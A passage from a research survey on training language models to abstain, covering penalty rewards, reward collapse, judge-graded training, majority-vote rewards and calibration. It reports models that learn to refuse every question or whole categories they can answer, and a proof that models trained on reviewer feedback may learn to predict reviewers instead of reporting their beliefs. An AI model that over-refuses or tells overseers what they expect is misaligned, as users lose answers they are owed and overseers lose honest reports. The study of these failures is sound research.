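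| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini guesses too, and its accuracy is slightly higher than o4-mini's. The share of questions GPT-5-mini answers rises by about 62 percentage points, but the share it answers correctly rises by only about 6 points, which suggests that it had chosen its abstentions well.

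Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if it includes its own scoring rule. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the model should abstain when it is less than 50% likely to be right. They used such questions to test whether a developer would gain by adopting a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its two answers disagree.

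Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered the scores of all four frontier models tested. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61 and Grok 4 from 0.49 to 0.36. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 for errors, the safeguard raised every score, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. It also helped slightly when the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, but there the experimenters changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

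The experiment therefore shows that open rubrics would stop penalising developers for caution. Nobody has tested whether companies would then train their models differently. Users also rarely state a penalty when they ask a question, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model in everyday use would have to estimate how much an error would matter.

### Labels that say "I don't know"

The most direct way to train abstention is to show the model examples of it. Zhang and colleagues describe a family of supervised methods that includes R-Tuning, a method from 2024.

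1. Put each training question to the model and record its answer.
2. Compare the answer with the answer key.
3. If the model was right, keep the correct answer as the training target. If it was wrong, make "I don't know" the target.
4. Train the model to reproduce the targets.

The idea is that the model will pick up what its failures have in common and abstain on similar questions that it hasn't seen.

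Step 3 treats knowledge as all or nothing. Suppose a model gives the right opening year for a village library three times in ten. If the developer asks once, the question has a 30% chance of being labelled as known. Asking ten times gives a better estimate, but the developer has to choose how many right answers count as knowing, which amounts to choosing Chow's threshold. It also takes ten times the computation.

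The labels also describe one version of one model. Any later training that teaches the model new facts, or makes it forget old ones, leaves some labels out of date.

### Rewarding abstention

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses during training instead of learning from fixed labels. A program scores these responses against the answer key, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. A ternary reward gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. These are the scores behind Chow's rule, so a model that maximised this reward would follow that rule.

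Training a model to abstain would be unnecessary if a prompt could produce the same behaviour. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested prompting on eleven frontier models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, using school mathematics, medical and graduate-level science questions. Each model was told that it could abstain and that it would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. A model that answered every question and got 95% right would average 0.95 − 100 × 0.05 = −4.05 points per question. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, whatever the penalty, while getting more than 10% wrong.

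Kalai and colleagues found a somewhat stronger effect a few months later. Their four newer models did abstain more as the stated threshold rose, though not nearly enough. The difference may be partly due to the questions, since a model has more reason to doubt its answer about an obscure date than a sum it has just worked through.

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained small models with the ternary reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They started with puzzles in which the solver has to work out which islanders are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 80,000 of these puzzles, each with five to seven islanders. When trained without a penalty for wrong answers, the model answered every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong, and it abstained on about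 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones.

Training was less smooth at higher penalties. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles at step 80 but only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining every puzzle.

They repeated the experiment with competition mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter model. The table gives results for three training penalties. The last three columns, calculated from the same results, give the points each model would earn per 100 questions with different point deductions for errors.

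| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Score if errors cost 0 | Score if errors cost 1 | Score if errors cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 89 | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 88 | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 63 | 60 | 35 |

Of these three models, the one trained with a given penalty works best at that penalty. Across all five penalties in the experiment, the matching model was best at three. Training with a penalty of 1 seems worthwhile, since it removes nearly half the errors and loses only one right answer per hundred questions. Compared with the model trained without a penalty, the model trained with a penalty of 10 gives up about three right answers for each error it avoids, which makes sense only if errors are very harmful.

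A company with several uses for a model would therefore need several models. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train a single model that read the penalty from its prompt. It abstained only slightly more as the penalty rose, and it didn't match the specialized models.

The models can also be chained, with each question going first to the most cautious model and passing to a less cautious one after each abstention. The chain solves 88.1% of the island puzzles in an average of 2.2 attempts. This saves computation, but the user always gets an answer because the last model never abstains.

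TruthRL, another method from 2025, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at 0.5. Zhang and colleagues retrained the models with abstention rewards of −0.5 and +0.5. In theory, these move the threshold to 0.25 and 0.75, so coverage should fall substantially as the reward rises. In practice, the reward hardly controlled coverage. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, coverage varied by less than five percentage points. In the ninth, it rose from 38% with the lowest abstention reward to 46% with the highest.

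### How the reward can silence a model

A badly chosen penalty only partly explains why the model ended up declining every puzzle. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that the ternary reward can drive a model towards declining every question, including those it answers well. Their proof assumes that answering every question loses points on average, that the model chooses during training whether to answer or abstain, and that its choices depend on shared parameters with a limited range, so that a change made for one question affects the others.

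Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and declining scores 0. Half the training questions are easy, and the model has a 90% chance of answering them correctly. The other half are hard, and its chance is 20%. Answering an easy question earns 0.6 points on average and answering a hard one loses 2.2, so the best policy is to answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones. A model that answers everything loses an average of 0.8 points per question.

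Suppose the model answers with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is a number that the network computes. If answering a question earns m points on average, training pushes v by an amount proportional to

P(1 − P) × m.

Developers usually add a second force, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. It relies on KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and researchers call it the KL anchor. If v started at v₀ and the anchor has strength β, it pulls v back by

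P(1 − P) × β(v₀ − v).

Both expressions contain P(1 − P), which approaches zero as P does. The reward's effect weakens because the model learns only from responses it generates, so a model that answers once in ten thousand attempts rarely receives the point an answer would have earned. The anchor's effect weakens because this form of KL divergence weights each kind of response by how often the model now gives it, so answers that have nearly disappeared have almost no weight.

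None of this would matter if every question had its own v. Training would then move the model towards answering the easy questions and abstaining on the hard ones, and Che and colleagues prove that such a model ends up close to Chow's rule. In a neural network, though, questions share parameters. The table shows the extreme case in which all questions share a single v, for a model that starts by answering 88% of them, with β = 0.01.

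| Chance of answering | Average reward | Reward's push towards abstaining | Anchor's pull towards answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | −0.70 | 0.084 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 10% | −0.08 | 0.072 | 0.004 |
| 1% | −0.008 | 0.008 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01% | −0.00008 | 0.00008 | 0.00001 |

The average reward improves on every line because the model loses less when it answers fewer questions. An engineer watching the reward curve would see steady progress while coverage fell toward zero. Che and colleagues show that the remaining loss roughly halves each time the training time doubles. The anchor would eventually balance the push toward declining, but in their example with β = 0.01, this happens only when the model answers about one question in ten trillion.

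The KL penalty anchoring the model to its starting point is also too weak to prevent this. For a model that began by answering 88% of questions, abstaining on all of them has a KL divergence of about 2.1. Multiplying by 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.02 points, while abstaining saves 0.70. Standard RLHF uses this direction of the KL divergence. The reverse direction would weight responses by how often the starting model gave them, which would make the penalty for never answering infinite.

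Che and colleagues tested the theory on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a mix of trivia questions on which answering everything loses points. They tracked 500 questions that the model answered well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had kept the knowledge. They then repeated the training with one change, switching off the reward signal from the hard questions. The median stayed at 1.000, which is good evidence that losses on the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones.

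A model with 7 billion parameters collapsed just as fast, even though it initially abstained on about half of the questions it could answer. It answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, with a median back at 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. The theory predicts that recovery is possible but very slow. This was a single run, and the smaller model showed no recovery within 8,000 steps.

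How often this happens in practice depends mostly on the first condition. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 test of factual knowledge on which at least 33 of some 36 public models scored below zero with a penalty of only 1. But TruthRL reduced errors without runaway refusal, and Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions were easy enough that answering scored above zero on average. The island puzzles are consistent with this explanation. With a penalty of 20, a model must be right more than 95% of the time for answering everything to score above zero, and the model that always answered was right on roughly 82%. The experiments by Che and colleagues also forced the model to choose between answering and refusing with its first word. Nobody has tested whether training collapses the same way when models refuse in free text.

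### How group normalisation moves the threshold

GRPO, a popular training algorithm, adds its own distortion. It generates a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps the size of the training signal steady across questions.

Suppose the penalty is 9, the group size G is 16, and the model answers so rarely that a group contains fifteen abstentions and one answer. If the answer is wrong, the rewards are −9 and fifteen zeros, with an average of −0.56 and a standard deviation of 2.18. The normalised score of the answer is (−9 + 0.56)/2.18 = −3.87. If the answer is right, the average is 0.06, the standard deviation is 0.24, and the normalised score is (1 − 0.06)/0.24 = +3.87.

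In general, the lone answer gets +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, however large the penalty λ is. A wrong answer therefore counts as much as a right one, and training encourages an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. This makes the threshold 0.5 instead of the 0.9 the developer asked for.

When the model answers more often, its groups contain several answers and the penalty works as intended again. If the model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, training therefore pushes it towards answering when answers are rare and towards abstaining when they are common. The model settles at about one answer in G attempts, where G is the group size, so its abstention rate on such questions depends on a number that engineers normally choose for other reasons. TruthRL avoids this problem because a penalty of 1 already puts the threshold at 0.5.

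Some algorithms discard groups in which every response earned the same reward and generate new ones. Che and colleagues show that this uses more responses for each training step but leaves the average training signal from the reward unchanged for a given number of generated responses. It is therefore unlikely to help with a model that nearly always abstains.

Two methods from 2026, TIAR and UCPO, replace the fixed credit for abstaining with one that changes during training. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this can fully solve the problem, because the collapse comes from vanishing training signals. But the proof doesn't rule it out, since Che and colleagues say that changing the score or how the algorithm normalises it could work. TIAR, like TruthRL, used a penalty of 1, so its success is weak evidence of how it would perform with higher penalties.

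### Training a confidence report instead

The repair that Che and colleagues propose is to remove abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Write y = 1 if the answer is right and y = 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

α × y + 1 − (y − c)².

The part after α × y is the Brier score. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its average is highest when the speaker states the true probability. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 0.7 gives an average score of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for reporting 1 and 0.75 for reporting 0.5.

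If p is the true probability and c is the reported confidence, training pushes c toward p in proportion to 2(p − c). This push has no P(1 − P) factor, because the model reports a confidence every time, and it weakens only as c approaches p. If a model reports zero confidence in everything, training pushes its reports strongly back up.

The α × y term keeps the model from raising its score on hard questions by giving wrong answers on purpose. With the Brier score alone, a model that honestly reports its confidence averages 0.76 on an answer with a 40% chance of being right, but it scores 1 if it gives an answer that is certainly wrong and reports 0. With α = 2, the honest attempt averages 1.56 and the deliberate failure still scores 1. Che and colleagues prove that for any α above 1, making an answer more likely to be right raises its expected score at every level of confidence.

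Abstention applies only when the model is in use. The operator picks λ, and the system withholds any answer whose reported confidence is no higher than λ/(1 + λ). Operators can therefore use the same model with a threshold of 0.5 for a pub quiz and 0.99 for lift inspections.

During this training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model finished with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy, again in a single run. The researchers trained a simple probe to read each model's confidence from its internal activity instead of asking the model to state it in words.

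That detail may explain a conflicting result. On the mathematics questions, Mohamadi and colleagues compared a model trained with their ternary reward to one trained to state its confidence, which answered only when that confidence passed a threshold. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the ternary reward did better at every other penalty level, especially the high ones. Che and colleagues cite evidence that a model's stated confidence follows how committed it is to an answer more closely than whether the answer is right. So the theoretical case for training confidence separately is strong, but the practical benefit may depend on how the system reads the confidence.

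### Better answers or better abstentions

A model can make fewer errors after abstention training for two reasons. It may have become better at choosing what to withhold, or it may simply know more of the answers. Zhang and colleagues separate the two. Let r₀ be the model's error rate before training, when it answers everything, and let C be its coverage afterwards. Its risk is then

risk = r₀/C − A − D(1 − C)/C.

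A, the answering ability gained, is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, as a share of the questions answered. D, the distinguishing ability, is the share of declined questions that the model got wrong before training.

Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and after training it withholds answers to 300, of which it had originally got 252 (84%) wrong. Abstaining on those leaves 148 errors among 700 answers, a risk of 21.1%. If training also corrected a net 35 of the remaining answers, 113 errors are left and the risk is 16.1%. Someone who saw only the drop from 40% to 16.1% might credit all of it to learning when to abstain.

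Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, using three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. They compared it with the same models before training, which withheld answers below a confidence threshold set so that both versions answered the same share of questions. When confidence was measured by the probability of the answer's words, 59.5% of the withheld answers were wrong. With semantic entropy, the figure was 84.6%, against 84.3% for TruthRL, so abstention training gave the models no advantage over semantic entropy in choosing what to withhold. Training did correct some wrong answers, a gain averaging 5.1 percentage points of the answers given, which accounts for TruthRL's lower risk.

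They concluded that a developer might as well train for accuracy alone and use a threshold to decide when the model abstains. Their method rewards a right answer with +1 and anything else with −1, then adds a probe to estimate whether each answer is right. The table compares average risk at equal coverage, where "threshold only" is the model before this training, with a threshold on semantic entropy.

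| Coverage set to match | Risk of that method | Threshold only | Accuracy training, then threshold on a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than applying a threshold to the model they started from, which requires no additional training. Researchers missed this while they were reporting single scores at different levels of coverage.

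The comparison with TruthRL is much closer. Across all three versions of TruthRL's reward, the two-stage approach had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons and was ahead by 1.5 percentage points on average. That lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, where it was 5 points ahead; it was slightly behind on the other two models. Its firmer advantage is that an operator can move the threshold after training to get more or fewer answers. A threshold added to a TruthRL model can only withhold more answers, because it can't recover those the model already declines to give.

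Most of the two-stage approach's gain came from better answers. Accuracy training raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in every combination of model and question set. At equal coverage, it lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons with the untrained model. But it often weakened the confidence signals that need no labels, most of all in the Llama model, where semantic entropy and P(True) became noticeably worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe stayed effective because the researchers retrained it after the accuracy training, on a fresh set of answers that they could check against the answer key.

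## Learning to abstain without an answer key

Training a model to abstain normally relies on an answer key, which doesn't exist for questions that people can't check. Developers can instead train the model on questions that people can check and hope that what it learns carries over to the rest, or they can have a judge, usually another language model, score the answers without a key.

### Carrying the habit over from checkable questions

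With very little training, a model that learns to abstain in one subject can also start to abstain in others. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained models on a single question. It asks what a 36-minute payphone call costs if the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but leaves out the initial rate. The method needs no answer key. A frozen copy of the model gets an instruction to abstain if the question lacks necessary information, and the model learns to imitate the copy without getting that instruction itself.

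After ten training steps on a question with a missing rate, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 86% of unanswerable questions, up from 47%. The improvement extended to history and graduate-level science. The share of answerable questions it got right fell from 91% to 87%. The gain in abstention disappeared when Li and Gu put the rate back into the training question.

Like the reasoning models that Tsvilodub and colleagues tested, the untrained model often detected missing information but answered anyway. The ten steps changed what it did after detecting the gap. This helps only when a question visibly lacks information, and a request for a Japanese condolence letter does not.

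Other training has generalized poorly. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on questions about dated events, some of which had no answer, and then tested them on general reading questions. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable reading questions, but also on 1,047 answerable ones. After reinforcement learning, it abstained on only 11 unanswerable questions and 4 answerable ones. The reward was up to 2 points for a right answer and 1 for a correct abstention, and only about one in eight training questions was unanswerable, so the model may have learned that answering usually earns more reward. When Zhou and colleagues raised that share to half, the model abstained on everything.

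Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, ran a more careful test of two methods on Qwen3-14B. One method used reinforcement learning with penalties for errors. The other left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector, on 2,000 questions from the trivia set TriviaQA, to estimate whether each answer was right. They trained each method three times with different random seeds, and tested at thresholds they had not used to train the answering model. After adjusting the selector's estimates on 500 more TriviaQA questions, they applied the selector without further changes to NQ-Open, a set of short factual questions.

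| Threshold for answering | TriviaQA: questions answered | TriviaQA: answers right | NQ-Open: questions answered | NQ-Open: answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 41% | 84% | 15% | 54% |
| 85% | 21% | 89% | 4% | 66% |

On TriviaQA, the selector's answers were right more often than each threshold required. On NQ-Open they fell short of both thresholds, so the system would have scored better by never answering. A partial human review found that the automatic grading had marked some right answers wrong. Correcting these errors nearly eliminated the loss on NQ-Open but did not establish a gain. The reinforcement learning results were less clear, because the effect of each training change varied between seeds. All four versions averaged below zero on NQ-Open.

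The selector still ranked NQ-Open answers fairly well (AUROC 0.79, compared with 0.85 on TriviaQA), but its probabilities were too high. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a similar problem with a probe trained on trivia, where the model was right 73% of the time, and tested on mathematics, where it was right 94% of the time. The probe still ranked the answers well, but its probabilities no longer matched how often the model was right.

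Some methods have transferred better to new problems. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe trained on school mathematics worked nearly as well on olympiad problems as one trained on those problems. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training a model only on mathematics made its confidence much more accurate on obscure factual questions, although the model could answer very few of them. Such gains should still be compared with simpler methods. In *You Only Pass Once* (2026), abstention learned on one dataset carried over to another, but overall accuracy there was 68.2%, against 70.2% from prompting the original model.

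Even where the ranking carries over to a new subject, setting the threshold still requires labelled questions from that subject. All of these tests measured transfer between sets of questions with known answers, because nobody could have scored the results otherwise.

### Why correct feedback may not teach honesty

A model could pass all of those tests and still have learned the wrong habit. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) analyse how to train a model to report what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. An honest answer can be false if the model is mistaken, but they prove that for a sufficiently capable model with enough information, honest and truthful answers are the same, so a developer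 who rewards true answers also rewards honesty.

In practice, though, the reward depends on a reviewer. The model earns 1 point if its answer matches the reviewer's best guess and 0 otherwise. It can earn the point by giving its own best guess about the truth or by predicting what the reviewer thinks. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained on an engineer's verdicts to judge whether computer code is correct. The table gives three possible cases.

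| Code | Truth | Engineer's verdict | Honest model's answer | Answer of a model predicting the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple sorting routine that works | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A loop that obviously never ends | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| A long program with a subtle fault | Faulty | Correct | Faulty | Correct |

Suppose the developers are careful and train only on code the engineer can judge reliably, such as the sorting routine and the endless loop. On all of this code,

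honest answer = truth = engineer's verdict.

Both ways of answering therefore produce the same outputs and earn the same rewards in training. Even a million more examples of this kind wouldn't distinguish them. They differ only on the program with the subtle fault, and the developers leave out such programs because the engineer would misjudge them.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if the reviewer makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every fully capable model will predict the reviewer's judgments, because that earns the most reward. This is a good argument against using human approval to train models on uncheckable questions. But they also prove that feedback without mistakes doesn't guarantee honesty. If the reviewer would make mistakes outside training, a method that chooses between models only by their performance in training may still produce one that predicts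 the reviewer's judgments.

They don't estimate how likely that is. Real training might favour honest models, perhaps because honesty is easier to learn. A developer who could read a model's beliefs from its activations would also have information that the theorem assumes the developer lacks. The proof also assumes that the model and its developers describe the world using the same variables.

The models in the proof always give a single best guess, but the same ambiguity arises when a model can abstain. It could learn to withhold answers that are probably wrong, or answers that a reviewer would probably mark wrong. Suppose a draft of the condolence letter contains a phrase that would offend the family. A model that predicts errors would withhold the draft, while one that predicts reviewers' judgments would hand it over, because the sender reads no Japanese and would approve it. On trivia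 questions with an accurate answer key, the two models would get the same score.

### Letting a judge supply the reward

With a judge, developers can train models on questions that have no answer key. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what models learn from this in 814 training runs. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A model scored 1 if the judge accepted its answer, 0 if the judge rejected it, and 0.5 for any "I don't know", warranted or not. Answering therefore had a higher expected score than abstaining only if the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

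Some graders used an answer key. Others were language models of roughly the same size as the ones in training. They were given only the question and the trained model's answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Yue and Vance hid the correct answers from these graders but kept them to measure the effects of the training.

The natural setting is to accept any answer that the judge gives more than a 50% chance of being correct. At this setting, one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70% to 80% of answers, many of them wrong, and the models it trained learned to answer nearly everything. To teach abstention, Yue and Vance had to make the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, each judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained model's answers. The Qwen judge grading Llama rejected anything it rated at 98% or lower, including "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which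 it rated at 96%.

Yue and Vance then asked the trained models for the capitals of 270 former states, such as Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, and 65 present-day ones. None of these questions had appeared in training. Before training, Llama knew 187 of the former capitals and all 65 present-day ones. After training with the strict Qwen judge, Llama said "I don't know" to 98% of the former capitals it had known, but to only 1% of the present-day ones.

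When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", the trained models gave the right capital for 94% of the questions they had declined to answer, so training had not erased most of those answers.

### How twelve verdicts removed a category

Of the 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered twelve about capitals of former states, but the strict Qwen judge rejected eleven of those answers. To test whether so few verdicts could have caused the refusals, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. They tried this with a mild list, which accepted about as many answers as the answer key would, and with a strict list copied from another judge. The table shows how many questions about former capitals Llama then declined, among those it had previously answered correctly.

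| Verdicts on the twelve answers | Mild list | Strict list |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted | 5% | 31% |
| Four rejected | not tested | 85% |
| All rejected | 90% | 97% |

Each figure averages two or three runs. The 31% is uncertain because its two runs gave 9% and 54%. In every comparison, though, every run with all twelve rejected gave a higher figure than any run with all twelve accepted.

After training with the strict judges, Llama became more extreme than they were, declining 62% to 95% of the former-capital questions that its own judge would have accepted. A judge that was merely more doubtful about one type of question could therefore produce a model that declined nearly all questions of that type. Yue and Vance confirmed this with a second category, questions asking which country a place is in. Llama declined 83% of the questions it had been confident and correct about, compared with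 42% after training with equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

Correct verdicts on individual answers had much less effect on how models handled new questions. Models trained with the answer key chose which questions to answer no better than an untrained model that sampled 32 answers and abstained where they disagreed most. The best graders' knowledge corrected only about one extra answer per hundred. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that abstention training is no better than a strong confidence signal at choosing which answers to withhold. Learning that one answer was right helps a model little with an unrelated question, but when its answers to a recognisable type of question are repeatedly rejected, it can apply that pattern to new questions of the same type.

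The usual statistics would not reveal the loss. Yue and Vance compared models trained by strict judges with equally cautious models whose graders had rejected right answers at random. Per hundred new questions, the models with strict judges declined 25.5 that they could have answered, and the others declined 26.6. The totals were almost the same, but the strict judges had concentrated the refusals in certain categories. At the mild setting, Llama trained with the Qwen judge declined 42% of the questions about former capitals whose answers it had known, even though its score was close to its score with the lenient judge and it gave only a third as many wrong answers.

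Adding more judges did not help. A majority vote of five judges, set to the strictest level, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers. When one judge rejected a right answer, most of the others usually did too. After training, the Qwen model declined to answer for 85% of the former capitals it had known, and Llama for 95%. A more lenient vote would have rejected only two to four of the twelve answers, but Yue and Vance didn't train a model with it.

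With a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, neither model declined to name any of the capitals it had known. That is encouraging for trivia, but it doesn't show what happens when the judge cannot work out the answer. Ignorance also wasn't the weaker judges' only problem. In a separate trivia test, the Qwen judge could itself answer 67% to 81% of the questions on which it had rejected right answers at the strict setting.

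Developers can look for such doubts before training, without an answer key. They can take the answers that a model gives almost every time and count how many the judge rejects for each type of question. The strict judges rejected 75% of these answers about former states, compared with 39% to 46% overall. But with mild judges, the counts barely predicted which types of question Llama would stop answering.

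### Rewarding the model's own majority answer

Because the graders' knowledge added so little, Yue and Vance also tried training without a judge or an answer key.

1. Before training, ask the model each question 32 times.
2. If at least 20 of the answers agree, treat that answer as correct.
3. If fewer agree, accept no answer, so that only "I don't know" earns points.
4. Train the model with these verdicts.

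Across two models and three sets of questions, this method scored 0.2 points out of 100 lower than training with the answer key, well within the margin of error. The models also still answered most of the questions about former capitals that they had known before. Qwen declined 9% of these and Llama declined 11%. The method mainly teaches the model to do in one attempt what it could already do by sampling 32 answers and taking a vote.

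Rewarding a model for agreement among its answers also rewards confident errors, because a model can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a correct one. A model that always says the Hundred Years' War lasted 100 years would earn a full point for that wrong answer.

Yue and Vance's data show some of the harm from training models on their own majority answers. They call an error confident if at least 20 of the 32 sampled answers repeat it. Models trained this way still gave wrong answers to 66% of the questions on which they had made confident errors, compared with 50% after training with the answer key. The worst case was Qwen on TriviaQA, where an answer was as likely to be right as wrong only when about 29 of the 32 samples agreed. Requiring only 20 to agree rewarded many answers that were probably wrong, and the model scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Requiring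 27 fixed this, but choosing that number still takes a sample of questions with known answers.

Harder questions would probably make the problem worse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a test on graduate-level science in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time even when more than 80% of its answers agreed. If abstaining earns 0.5 points, these answers, which are right 52% of the time, earn an average of only 0.02 points more. If errors were serious enough to justify a 75% threshold, the model should withhold all of these answers, but the majority method would reward them.

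Asking again in a different way doesn't reliably expose these errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the science questions for every person who ran the test, across different prompts, though a minority of those questions seemed ambiguous or mislabelled. Training a model to follow instructions may add to the problem. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on models before such training and 0.51 afterwards, barely better than guessing.

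### Hidden answers and missing answers

Yue and Vance measured these effects using only questions with known answers. Hiding the answers from the judge reproduces one feature of uncheckable questions, because the reward then comes from an opinion nobody corrects. The lost capitals are therefore a warning that a judge that often rejects one type of answer could teach a model to abandon that type, whether or not an answer key exists. Human reviewers who distrust AI on legal questions, for example, might have the same effect, although Yue and Vance didn't test human judges.

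There is less reason to expect the majority method to keep working. It did well because the models' agreed answers were mostly right. Among answers that Llama gave at least 31 times out of 32, 92% were correct. The models had learned these facts from existing text. No text contains the outcome of the couple's ten-year mortgage, and 32 answers in favour of a fixed rate may show only that the same advice appeared many times in the model's training text. Without knowing how many of those answers are right, nobody can yet tell how much agreement to require.

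Longer answers are also harder to compare. A program can easily tell whether 32 capitals match, but 32 condolence letters will all differ in wording, and someone has to decide which differences matter. In one attempt to study open-ended requests, Yue and Vance had judges score responses to harmless and harmful requests. The judges' rejections of harmless answers didn't concentrate in particular categories, so Yue and Vance had no pattern to test and trained no model.

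Even the 94% recovery rate depends on the answer key. If developers also blocked "I don't know" on uncheckable questions, the model would produce answers, but the developers couldn't tell whether an answer was recovered knowledge or a forced guess.

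## Hedged answers and what readers do with them

Readers still get an answer when a model hedges, so a developer using the fallback might let the model answer questions that people can't check, provided that it hedges. How safe this is depends on whether the model hedges the answers that are wrong and on what readers do when they see a hedge.

### Forms of hedging

The couple choosing a mortgage could get a hedged answer in at least five forms.

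| Form | Example | What the couple can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal qualifier | "The fixed rate will probably be cheaper." | Be more careful, without knowing how much more |
| Probability | "There's a 70% chance that the fixed rate will be cheaper." | Compare it with the threshold their stakes call for |
| Range | "Over ten years, the fixed rate will cost between $9,000 less and $4,000 more." | See whether they could afford the worst figure |
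| List of assumptions | "The fixed rate will be cheaper, assuming that you don't sell the house early." | Compare the assumption with their own plans |
| Rival answers | "Fixed if interest rates rise, variable if they fall." | Prepare for both, or pick the one that would hurt less if wrong |

Only the probability can be used directly in Chow's rule. If the penalty for a wrong choice is 3, the threshold is 75%, so a probability of 70% falls short. A range adds the size of the possible loss, but it needs its own probability, because a wide enough range always contains the right answer. Assumptions and rival answers leave part of the decision to the couple, who have better information than any model about whether they might sell the house.

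### Calibration and the Brier score

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose a chatbot answered 200 questions about leases, and courts later settled all of them. It gave 100 answers with 90% confidence, and 70 were right. It gave the other 100 with 60% confidence, and 55 were right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 5 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers, which is 12.5 points.

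A chatbot can have zero calibration error and still be little help. If it had stated 62.5% confidence in every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated, since 125 of the 200 answers were right, but tenants couldn't have told which ones to doubt. Researchers therefore usually report AUROC as well.

The Brier score, which Che and colleagues built into their training reward, reflects both qualities. In its usual form, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a court will strike out the tenant's clause, and one forecaster honestly says 70% while another says 95%.

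| | Honest forecast, 70% | Overstated forecast, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Court strikes out the clause | (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 |
| Court upholds the clause | (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 | (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025 |
| Expected score | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.9025 = 0.27 |

If the court strikes out the clause, which is the more likely result, the overstated forecast scores better than the honest one. The honest forecaster scores better only on average, so it takes many cases to tell them apart from one who overstates.

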